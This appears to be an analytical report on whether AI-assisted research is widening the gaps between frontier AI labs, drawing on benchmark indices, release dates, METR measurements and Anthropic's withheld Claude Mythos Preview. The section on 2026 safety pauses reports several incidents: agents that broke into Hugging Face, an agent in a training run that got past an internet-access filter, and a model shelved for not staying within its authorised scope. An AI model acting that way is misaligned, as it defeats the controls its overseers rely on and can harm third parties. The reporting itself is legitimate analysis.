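Even if METR's measurements are all correct, a doubling at Anthropic is consistent with both lead amplification and shared acceleration. In the earlier example of two labs 5 points apart, the gap grows to 20 points in a year if only the leader doubles its speed, and stays at 5 if both do. METR would measure the same doubling at the leader in both cases. OpenAI's researchers also began using agents heavily during 2026, so if agents caused most of the change at Anthropic, OpenAI might well have sped up too.

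The closest available comparison is with OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, on which its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 29 points a year for Anthropic's models since October. These rates may not be comparable, because the two indices cover different models and may use different scales. If they were comparable, Anthropic would be gaining almost 13 points a year on OpenAI, which would be obvious in public scores. The choice of data could account for much of the difference, since adding other developers' models to Anthropic's index, as METR did, cut the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4. The OpenAI figure also comes without an earlier rate calculated the same way, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has sped up.

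METR has evaluated models for OpenAI and other labs for years, as NDTV notes, so it could in principle repeat the measurement at other labs. It would need each lab's scores for internal models on the same benchmarks, the dates when staff could first use those models, and enough older models to measure the pace of progress before the lab adopted agents.

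## Release dates at the leading labs

METR has measured the pace of progress inside only one lab, but release dates are public for all the leading labs. These dates can show whether labs released better models more often once agents took over much of the coding, and whether some labs sped up more than others.

### Which releases count

This section counts a release if it gives ordinary customers or outside developers the lab's best general model so far. For models up to May 2026 with scores in Epoch AI's tables, "best" means scoring higher than the lab's earlier models. For other models, "best" follows the lab's own ranking. The count excludes smaller and cheaper models, versions made only for coding, and settings that let the same model reason for longer.

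| Lab | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep), o1 (5 Dec) | o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), 3.5 Sonnet update (22 Oct) | 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) |
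| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (8 Feb), 1.5 Pro (14 May), 1.5 Pro update (24 Sep), 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) | 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), 2.5 Pro update (5 Jun), 3 Pro (18 Nov) | 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 Argon (Oct), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 Nov) |
| xAI | Grok-1.5 (May), Grok-2 (13 Aug) | Grok 3 (17 Feb), Grok 4 (9 Jul) | Grok 4.6 (12 Aug), after other versions that are hard to rank |
| Meta | Llama 3 (18 Apr), Llama 3.1 (23 Jul) | Llama 4 (5 Apr) | Muse Spark (8 Apr), Muse Spark 1.1 (9 Jul), Muse Wonder (12 Oct) |

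Neuron Makers' *The Frontier* (2026) dates Claude Opus 4.8 only to May, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Gemini 4 Argon only to October. The missing days don't affect the medians below. Each interval counts toward the year in which it ended, and the number of intervals is in brackets.

| Lab | Median days between new best models, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 103 (2) | 126 (3) | 75 (5) |
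| Anthropic | 116 (2) | 75 (5) | 70 (6) |
| Google | 96 (3) | 104 (3) | 93 (3) |
| xAI | about 90 (1) | 165 (2) | unclear |
| Meta | 96 (1) | 256 (1) | 95 (3) |

The intervals between releases shortened clearly at OpenAI and Anthropic, but hardly at all at Google. Meta has returned to its 2024 pace after a year without a new best model. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that Llama 4 disappointed on benchmarks in April 2025 and that Meta then reorganised its AI work. xAI's pace in 2026 is uncertain, but it has not been especially fast lately. Grok 4.6 came out in mid-August, and according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 10 November.

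Anthropic's model releases came closer together in 2025, when it launched Claude Code, and OpenAI's did in 2026, when its researchers began using agents. Agents may have helped the labs finish models sooner, but reasoning models could also explain the pattern, because a lab can keep training one after the main run and release each improved version.

The medians also depend on a few close decisions about which models to count. OpenAI's figure for 2026 would fall from 75 days to 56 if it included GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. Anthropic's would fall from 70 to 48 if it included Claude Opus 5.5, which the company described as comparable to Fable 5.1 on most workloads. Google's figure for 2025 would fall from 104 to 64 if it included Gemini 2.0 Pro, an experimental version from that February.

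### Do OpenAI and Anthropic release more often than Google?

The number of new best models released by each leading lab varied more in 2026 than in 2024. In 2026, up to 18 November, Anthropic released six, OpenAI five and Google three. In 2024, Google released four, and Anthropic and OpenAI released three each.

Google's low count is mostly due to a gap of more than seven months between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. In that time Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro but kept improving its cheaper Flash models. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, a score of 156.3, compared with 156.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was out by September, may well have been better than 3.1 Pro. If both Flash models counted, Google would have five releases in 2026, as many as OpenAI and one fewer than Anthropic.

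### More releases or more progress

A lab's pace of progress is the product of two numbers:

points gained per year = releases per year × points per release

OpenAI's score on the ECI rose from 150 with GPT-5 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 17 points in 392 days. OpenAI made five releases in that time, counting Astra, so the average gain was 3.4 points per release. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives a starting score of 128 for the preceding period.

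| Period | New best models | Releases per year | Points per release | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 (451 days) | 4 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (392 days) | 5 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 15.8 |

OpenAI released new best models about 44 per cent more often in the later period, but each one improved on the last by about 38 per cent less, so progress per year did not increase. This is not good evidence that OpenAI slowed down, because the earlier period includes the one-off gain from the first reasoning models, and a 3-point error in Astra's score would put the later pace anywhere from 13 to 19 points a year. But progress clearly did not rise in proportion to the number of releases.

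Progress within the later period may have been uneven. OpenAI gained about 8 points in the 259 days up to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and almost 9 in the next 133 days, up to Astra. That would mean its pace roughly doubled at about the time its researchers began to rely on agents. However, Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 155.4 to 165.8, so a good part of the later gain could be measurement error. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that keeps its own index on a different scale, also found a clear improvement, with Astra 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

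Anthropic shows the opposite pattern. METR found that the company's models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterward, but the median time between releases barely changed, from 75 days to 70. If its public models followed the same trend, the average gain per release rose from about 3 points to between 5 and 6. This estimate is rough because METR's figures include unreleased models. Someone who looked only at release dates would see an acceleration at OpenAI, where the average pace did not rise, and miss the one METR measured at Anthropic.

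Google also shows that a lab can progress quickly with few releases. It went from 146.7 points with the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 156.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 259 days and two releases. OpenAI took 323 days and three releases to go from 147.3 with o3 to 156.1 with GPT-5.4.

### Names and staged access

Release dates can also mislead about the distance between labs. In general, delays to the leader's public models hide a growing lead, and delays to a follower's models make a lead appear to grow.

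Version names mostly distort a count of each lab's releases. OpenAI lists launches of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra between 3 September and 26 October, but only Astra was a new best model. OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Sol as "near-Astra". Anthropic sells one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Google dropped the names Pro and Flash with Gemini 4, so its new models no longer match its old product lines. Counting names would make OpenAI and Anthropic look much faster than a lab that sells fewer variants. If they are ahead, this would create false evidence that AI-assisted research has widened the gaps between labs.

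Staged access makes it unclear which date to use. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. By announcement dates, o3 came 15 days after o1, and GPT-5 followed 230 days later. xAI presented Grok 3 in February 2025, but Epoch AI gives an April release date for the version it scored. Recent delays have been shorter. Selected cyber defenders first got access to Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, according to NewsBricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026), and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release 13 days later.

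These delays matter most when the leader waits longer than its rivals to release a model, because release dates then make its lead look shorter than it is. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release. Staged access at the leader therefore hides any widening of the gap that AI-assisted research causes.

A release date also doesn't show whether a model stayed available. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that Anthropic had to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. The table still lists Fable 5 under its June release date. The withdrawal could have increased Anthropic's lead slightly if its own researchers kept access to models that its rivals could no longer buy.

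### Releases timed to rivals

Labs seem to time their releases around one another. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1 on the same day in July. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days. OpenAI also charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra as Anthropic did for Fable 5.2, at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. Some coincidences are inevitable with so many releases, but labs have an obvious commercial reason to respond quickly to their rivals. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since early 2024, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks.

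Release dates understate the gap between two labs when the leader holds back a finished model until its rival moves, or when the follower rushes out a model it would otherwise have tested for another month. Both practices hide any widening of the gap caused by AI-assisted research. Rivalry also gives every lab a reason to split its progress into more releases, which can look like shared acceleration even if AI has not sped up anyone's research.

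### Shelved models

Release dates don't capture shelved models, and the effect of this omission on the test depends on which lab shelved the model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. If OpenAI had released it, the company would probably have had two new best models in the 75 days after GPT-6 Astra instead of one. GPT-6 Astra had the top ECI score at the time, so the public record probably understated OpenAI's lead in October.

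Google was behind on the ECI when it shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, so the model's absence made the leaders appear to pull away. Someone testing for amplification in August 2026 would have compared the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models with a six-month-old Google flagship. A lab may also shelve a model because it is disappointing, in which case the missing release reflects a real weakness. Outsiders usually can't tell why a model was shelved.

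### The safety pauses of 2026

The two labs whose releases sped up most were also the ones that paused parts of their work for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on training aimed at deployment. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts, stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability and needed stronger safeguards before release.

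OpenAI began a broader pause after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The company said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

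Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Other training evidently continued, since Anthropic finished three internal models between July and October.

OpenAI had also resumed at least some work by the autumn. Its researchers used more agent time in October than ever before, so the restriction on tools was either short or applied only to models more capable than the ones they normally used. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of complex professional tasks, according to Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*. The release does not show when training resumed, because OpenAI may have done most of the work on this model before 20 September.

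The pauses are hard to see in the release dates. GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, exactly OpenAI's median interval between releases for the year, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1, almost exactly Anthropic's median. The effect may not appear until 2027, in models whose training the pauses interrupted. If so, Google, Meta and xAI will seem to catch up for reasons unrelated to how well any lab uses AI for research, and any amplification in favour of OpenAI or Anthropic will be harder to detect.

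A two-week pause is probably too short to show whether a lead compounds. If it does, the pause would set the lab back by more than two weeks of progress. But at 15 points a year, two weeks of progress is only about 0.6 points on the ECI, a fifth of the margin of error on a single score.

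## Gaps between the leading labs

The best source for how far a new model put a lab ahead of its rivals is Epoch AI's newest full ECI table, which runs to 1 September 2026. Release dates show only when the lab had the model. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores whenever it adds new results, so only scores from the same edition are comparable. The scores below come from the September edition unless noted, and a few differ by about two points from the older scores in the discussion of release dates.

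### First, second and third place

The table compares the best released models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including versions such as GPT-5.5 Pro that use more computation on each answer. The lag starts on the day the leading lab first had a model that scored at least as high as the follower's.

| Date | First | Second: gap, lag | Third: gap, lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2024 | Anthropic, 130.0 | OpenAI: 1.2 points, 0.3 months | Google: 2.8 points, 0.3 months |
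| 31 December 2024 | OpenAI, 142.7 | Google: 7.5 points, 3.6 months | Anthropic: 8.4 points, 3.6 months |
| 30 June 2025 | OpenAI, 147.5 | Google: 1.7 points, 2.5 months | Anthropic: 4.5 points, 2.5 months |
| 31 December 2025 | OpenAI, 155.1 | Google: 2.0 points, 0.7 months | Anthropic: 5.1 points, 4.8 months |
| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic, 162.5 | OpenAI: 0.8 points, 0.7 months | Google: 7.9 points, 4.8 months |
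| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, 162.5 | OpenAI: 0.8 points, 2.8 months | Google: 5.4 points, 3.2 months |

At the end of 2025, for example, Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.5, with 149.97 points. OpenAI had first reached that score with GPT-5 (150.00 points), released on 7 August. Anthropic's lag at the end of the year was therefore 146 days, or 4.8 months. It had been 3.6 months on 24 November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

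Tiny differences in score can change the measured lag a lot. If Opus 4.5 had scored 0.04 points higher, GPT-5 would have fallen just short of it, and the lag would have been counted from GPT-5 Pro on 7 October. The lag on release day would then have been 1.6 months instead of 3.6.

The gaps in points are steadier. The largest gap between first and second place was 7.5 points in December 2024, when OpenAI had the first reasoning models and people still did nearly all AI research. Google closed it by the end of March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the later dates in the table, second place was at most 2 points behind, and the top two were closer in mid-2026 than on any earlier date. The gap between first and third place has ranged from 4.5 to 8.4 points since the end of 2024, with no clear trend. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time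 horizon, so a lab in third place is at a substantial disadvantage.

Two days after the table ends, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose score of 167 is 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5's. This gap probably overstates OpenAI's lead, because Anthropic had released the newer Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both Astra and Fable 5.1 a score of 53 on its own index.

### Seventeen records, nine changes of lab

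The Decoder reported that the top model on the ECI changed 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. That makes the race between labs look more open than it was, because it counts changes of model rather than changes of lab. The September edition also has 17 records between February 2024 and June 2026. In eight of them a lab beat its own best model, and in the other nine the lead passed from one lab to another.

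OpenAI held first place for about 94 per cent of the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026. It lost the lead only twice, both times to Google, for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and 23 days that autumn. No single model led for long during this period, though. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

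OpenAI stayed ahead for most of this period, as lead amplification predicts. But it took the lead well before its researchers relied on agents, and lost it to Anthropic in the first half-year that they did.

### How long each lab took to reach the same score

A fairer test compares when the labs reached the same capability. The next table shows how many months after OpenAI each lab reached a given score. A model counts if its score rounds to the given score or higher.

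| Score | OpenAI's date | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 17 December 2024 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| 145 | 16 April 2025 | 5.5 | 0.5 earlier | 2.8 | 11.7 |
| 150 | 7 August 2025 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 155 | 11 December 2025 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 160 | 23 April 2026 | 1.5 | more than 4.3 | more than 4.3 | more than 4.3 |

Anthropic's lag behind OpenAI shrank from 5.5 to 1.5 months. The change is larger without the Pro versions, because OpenAI would then have reached 155 on the same day as Anthropic and 160 a month later.

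xAI's lag grew from 2.8 months to 8.0, which is the pattern that lead amplification predicts for a follower. Google's grew at the last step, but that step depends heavily on Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google shelved. Gemini 4 Argon, from October, was probably the first Google model above 160, which would put Google between five and a little over six months behind. One more good release on time would have removed most of that increase.

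Rounding affects the lags at 155 points but not those at 160. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98, which counts as 155. Without rounding, Anthropic would not have reached 155 until Opus 4.7, and its lag would be 4.1 months instead of 1.8. Google's lag would be 8.0 months instead of 2.3.

### Growth before and after October 2025

METR dated the acceleration inside Anthropic to October 2025. Public scores can be used to compare progress before and after that date at three labs, with each lab's best model before that month as the dividing point.

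| Lab | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16.9 (GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5) | 16.5 (GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 12.9 (Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 22.4 (Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5) |
| Google | 17.6 (Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

The three labs averaged about 16 points a year in both periods. Anthropic sped up, Google slowed down and OpenAI barely changed, so the public scores show no shared acceleration since October 2025. The last clear acceleration of the whole frontier came in about April 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to 15. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

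Anthropic's later rate depends heavily on one model, Fable 5. If the period ended with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the rate would be 16.4 points a year. The intervals around the scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 also imply a margin of about 5 points a year in either direction. Anthropic's progress probably accelerated, but the increase could be anything from modest to a doubling.

These figures are easier to reconcile with METR's 1.9 than with Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year for the frontier as a whole. The frontier trend could stay straight for several reasons while Anthropic's pace doubled.

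- **Other labs set nearly all the records.** Of the 13 models that define Epoch AI's reasoning trend, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. Anthropic spent 2025 below the line, so it could climb much faster than the line without bending it.
- **Anthropic started from a low baseline.** Its earlier pace of 12.9 points a year was well below that of OpenAI and Google. Compared with their pace, which was about 17, its later rate is an acceleration of 1.3 times and not 1.7.
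- **METR used a different index.** Anthropic built the AECI from Epoch AI's method and scores for around 300 models, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal. The online reference page *Epoch AI* warns that the overlap between internal and public data is too thin for a direct comparison of scores.
- **METR counted unreleased models.** thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that the estimate refers to the internal Model 4, whereas the Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic released in November is a variant of the older Model 3. Epoch AI's September table contains neither.

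### Did the early user of agents gain?

Anthropic should have gained on OpenAI by the middle of 2026 if its early start with coding agents gave it a large advantage. It went from 4.5 points behind in June 2025 to 0.8 points ahead a year later, a gain of 5.3 points.

That gain is larger than agents alone would plausibly have produced. In the earlier example, agents that tripled the speed of coding made a whole lab about 1.19 times as fast, which is worth about 3 points a year even if the rival's own agents don't speed it up. The other 2 points could equally come from measurement error, new staff, more chips or a larger model. Any of these could also explain the whole gain. Even if agents caused all of it, they narrowed the gap at the top, because the lab that gained was a follower catching up with the leader.

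The growth rates of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google since October 2025 are in the same order as FutureSearch's ranking of the three for automating research, which suggests a possible link. xAI, where FutureSearch saw no speed-up from AI, gained only 8.5 points a year between Grok 4 and Grok 4.6. If agents help every lab that uses them well, heavy users could pull away from the rest while staying close to one another.

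Google and Meta fit this correlation badly. Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, yet its last ECI record in the table is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. The share of code written by AI is evidently a poor guide to which lab is ahead. Meta gained 16.6 points a year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark 1.2, about as fast as OpenAI, although FutureSearch doubted that Meta's staff even used the company's own models for coding. With only five labs, one or two exceptions are enough to make the correlation unconvincing.

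### Labs that fell far behind

In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 129.0, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1 point less than the best model. Mistral, a French lab, was 2.5 points behind the best model that month. Both labs then fell so far behind that the gap is easier to measure against the frontier's trend line than against a single rival.

Since the spring of 2024 the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, so a lab whose best model is 12.5 points below the frontier is ten months behind. The first column of figures uses that trend, calculated in February 2026. The other two columns use Epoch AI's September trend, which rises slightly more slowly.

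| Lab | Longest lag up to February 2026 | Longest lag from March to 1 September 2026 | Lag on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.7 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Anthropic | 7.1 months | 4.7 months | 2.3 months |
| Google | 7.2 months | 8.3 months | 6.8 months |
| xAI | 11.5 months | 9.3 months | 7.7 months |
| Meta | 19.5 months | 22.4 months | 8.5 months |
| Mistral | 17.8 months | 21.1 months | 19.2 months |

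All the leading labs appear behind on 1 September because none had set a record since June. Two days later, Astra scored 167 points, which put OpenAI above the line again.

The timing suggests that coding agents did not cause Meta's and Mistral's decline. Meta's Llama 4 was already 11.6 points behind the best model in April 2025, and Mistral's Medium 3 was 11.7 points behind a month later. Coding agents had only just begun to spread within the leading labs then. Both companies had missed the move to reasoning models, which is a simpler explanation.

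Meta's recovery is even harder to reconcile with a strong form of lead amplification. By early April 2026, its best model was 25.5 points behind. Muse Spark, the first model from the reorganised company, scored 19.5 points higher than Llama 4 and cut Meta's lag behind the trend from 22 months to 6. If leads compounded quickly, a lab almost two years behind should not have been able to recover. Meta did so within a year, with money, new staff and methods that other labs had already shown to work. It has since improved by only 2.6 points in four months, half the pace of the frontier, so it will probably find keeping up harder than catching up.

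Mistral had no comparable recovery. Its Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scored 142.5, about the same as OpenAI's o1 had scored 16 months earlier. Mistral is much smaller than Meta and has far less to spend. The two cases suggest that how far a lab can catch up depends a good deal on its resources.

### Computing power and money

The ranking of the labs doesn't simply follow their supply of chips, the most obvious alternative explanation for any divergence. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 7.6 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later, though Epoch AI labels both figures speculative. Grok 4 still scored 3 points lower than GPT-5. Google and Meta can pay for data centres from two of the world's largest advertising businesses, yet both were behind OpenAI and Anthropic throughout the summer of 2026.

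After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 2.4 times as fast as Google's. By Greenblatt's formula, Anthropic would have needed almost seven times as much research compute as Google for compute alone to explain that difference. Google also needs chips for its search engine and cloud customers, but it is still hard to believe that it was so short of them for research. A failed or shelved model explains Google's slow months better.

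The compute used for one training run is also a poor measure of how much a lab uses for research, which includes thousands of smaller experiments. A lab may have plenty of hardware but use most of it to serve customers. Compute may therefore matter more to the gaps between labs than the comparison between Grok 4 and GPT-5 suggests.

The effect of revenue is harder to separate from that of AI-assisted research. Anthropic sells the same coding agent that its researchers use. If the agent improves, the researchers work faster and customers pay the company more, which lets it buy more chips and hire more staff. This is the customer loop from Sytsma's model. A growing lead for Anthropic would fit both explanations, and distinguishing them would require data on how the lab used the extra money and agent time.

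### What other rankings show

Other rankings also put the leading labs close together, though not always in the same order. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the best ratings of March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Meta had 1,335. A year earlier the top four were 97 points apart, and in early 2023 OpenAI was 205 points ahead of Google.

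Under the Elo formula used in chess, voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53 per cent of the time when the difference is 22 points, and 64 per cent when it is 97. But a model can improve in ways that an ordinary voter doesn't notice. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that labs can raise their Arena ratings by adapting to the site. xAI may be an example, since it ranked second on Arena when it was well behind OpenAI on the ECI.

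The labs are further apart on harder work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 led Arena's rankings for text, code and agents on 7 July 2026. In the agent ranking, it was 16.6 per cent above the average model, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 8.7 per cent above it. This gap matters more for lead amplification than a near-tie in chat, because agent work is closer to what a lab needs for its research. But the rankings date from two days before OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

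By November Google was back among the leaders. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, passing Gemini 4 Carbon. The results in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* differ by task:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
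|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding by agents) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, so even this comparison was soon out of date.

### How reliable are the gaps?

Most of the gaps between first and second place are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The 90 per cent intervals of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap almost completely, so the table can't reliably show which was better. The 5.4-point gap to Google is more certain, although the intervals of Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash still overlap slightly.

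The gap between two labs can appear to widen just because their models' scores are re-estimated. Epoch AI's May 2026 edition scored GPT-5.5 Pro 2.7 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. That gap was 6.2 points in the mid-2026 edition and 7.1 in the September one, although neither model had changed. Someone who recorded the latest figures every few months would have seen OpenAI's lead over Google grow by more than 4 points that summer. The rankings also changed between editions. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been the world's best model in February according to the May edition, and GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5 in the mid-2026 one.

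This is partly because the best models now score near the maximum on many benchmarks, so a few new, harder tests can widen the measured gaps between them. Epoch AI needs only four benchmark results to score a model, and some come from developers, who may publish only the favorable ones. Epoch AI also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit this bias. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which would raise their models' scores without making the models better at research.

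The index may also undervalue Claude. The strongest pattern Epoch AI found in its benchmark data was general capability, and the second was "Claudiness", its name for a profile of strengths typical of Anthropic's models. A single score leaves out most of that second pattern. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of any other lab's model on its own scale, while Fable 5's lead on the ECI was 0.8 points. Much of the difference arises because Artificial Analysis compared Fable 5 with the ordinary GPT-5.5, which Fable 5 leads by 3.8 points on the ECI.

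Fable 5's safeguards make its true level still harder to judge. When they block a question, the evaluator either counts a failure or lets the older Opus 4.8 answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. If the ECI undervalues all Claude models by a similar amount, Anthropic's position is too low but its growth rate is still right. But safeguards that arrived with Fable 5 would lower its score relative to earlier Claude models, so Anthropic may have gained more on OpenAI than the 5.3 points in the table.

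## Claude Mythos Preview, a model held back from release

Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest single candidate for a lead that grew, but Epoch AI's table doesn't include it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it would not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's hacking ability as the main reason. In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their developers didn't know about. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi could think of only one earlier model that its developer had at first kept from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2.

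Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. The partners included Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon's cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before outsiders heard of it.

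### How far it stood above earlier models

METR put the model's 50 per cent time horizon at 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It could give only a lower limit because few of its tasks take a person longer than 16 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses the close relationship between earlier models' AECI scores and their time horizons to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours, or 5.5 hours if the model has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Both estimates extrapolate from a few older models, and METR's longest task, at 30 hours, is too short to check the 40-hour estimate.

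The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take an expert more than 10 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. But a first completion can make progress look more abrupt than it is. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of the public test results, points out that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the steps in its best attempt.

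The test most relevant to lead amplification used an unpublished machine-learning problem. Outside testers checked whether a model could rediscover the five main insights behind the solution, a task they thought would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. Opus 4.6 found two and Mythos Preview found four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it ran short of time, and partly because it judged its own ideas badly and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem had a clear goal and quick feedback, which much AI research lacks.

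### Eight months of progress in two?

To check whether its progress had sped up, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the AECI scores of its best models, one before a chosen model and one after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was 1.86 when the lines met at Opus 4.5 and about 4.3 when they met at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Two months at 4.3 times the old pace would equal 8.6 months at the old pace, which is how some readers concluded that Anthropic had made over eight months of progress in two.

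The higher ratio depends on a single improvement, because Mythos Preview is the only new model after Opus 4.6. The later slope therefore mostly reflects the size of that improvement and the 61 days between the two models' dates. Placing the break at Opus 4.5 instead gives about eight months of progress in four and a half months from the same scores, which would leave almost no improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported wide error bars because few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model well, and it said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

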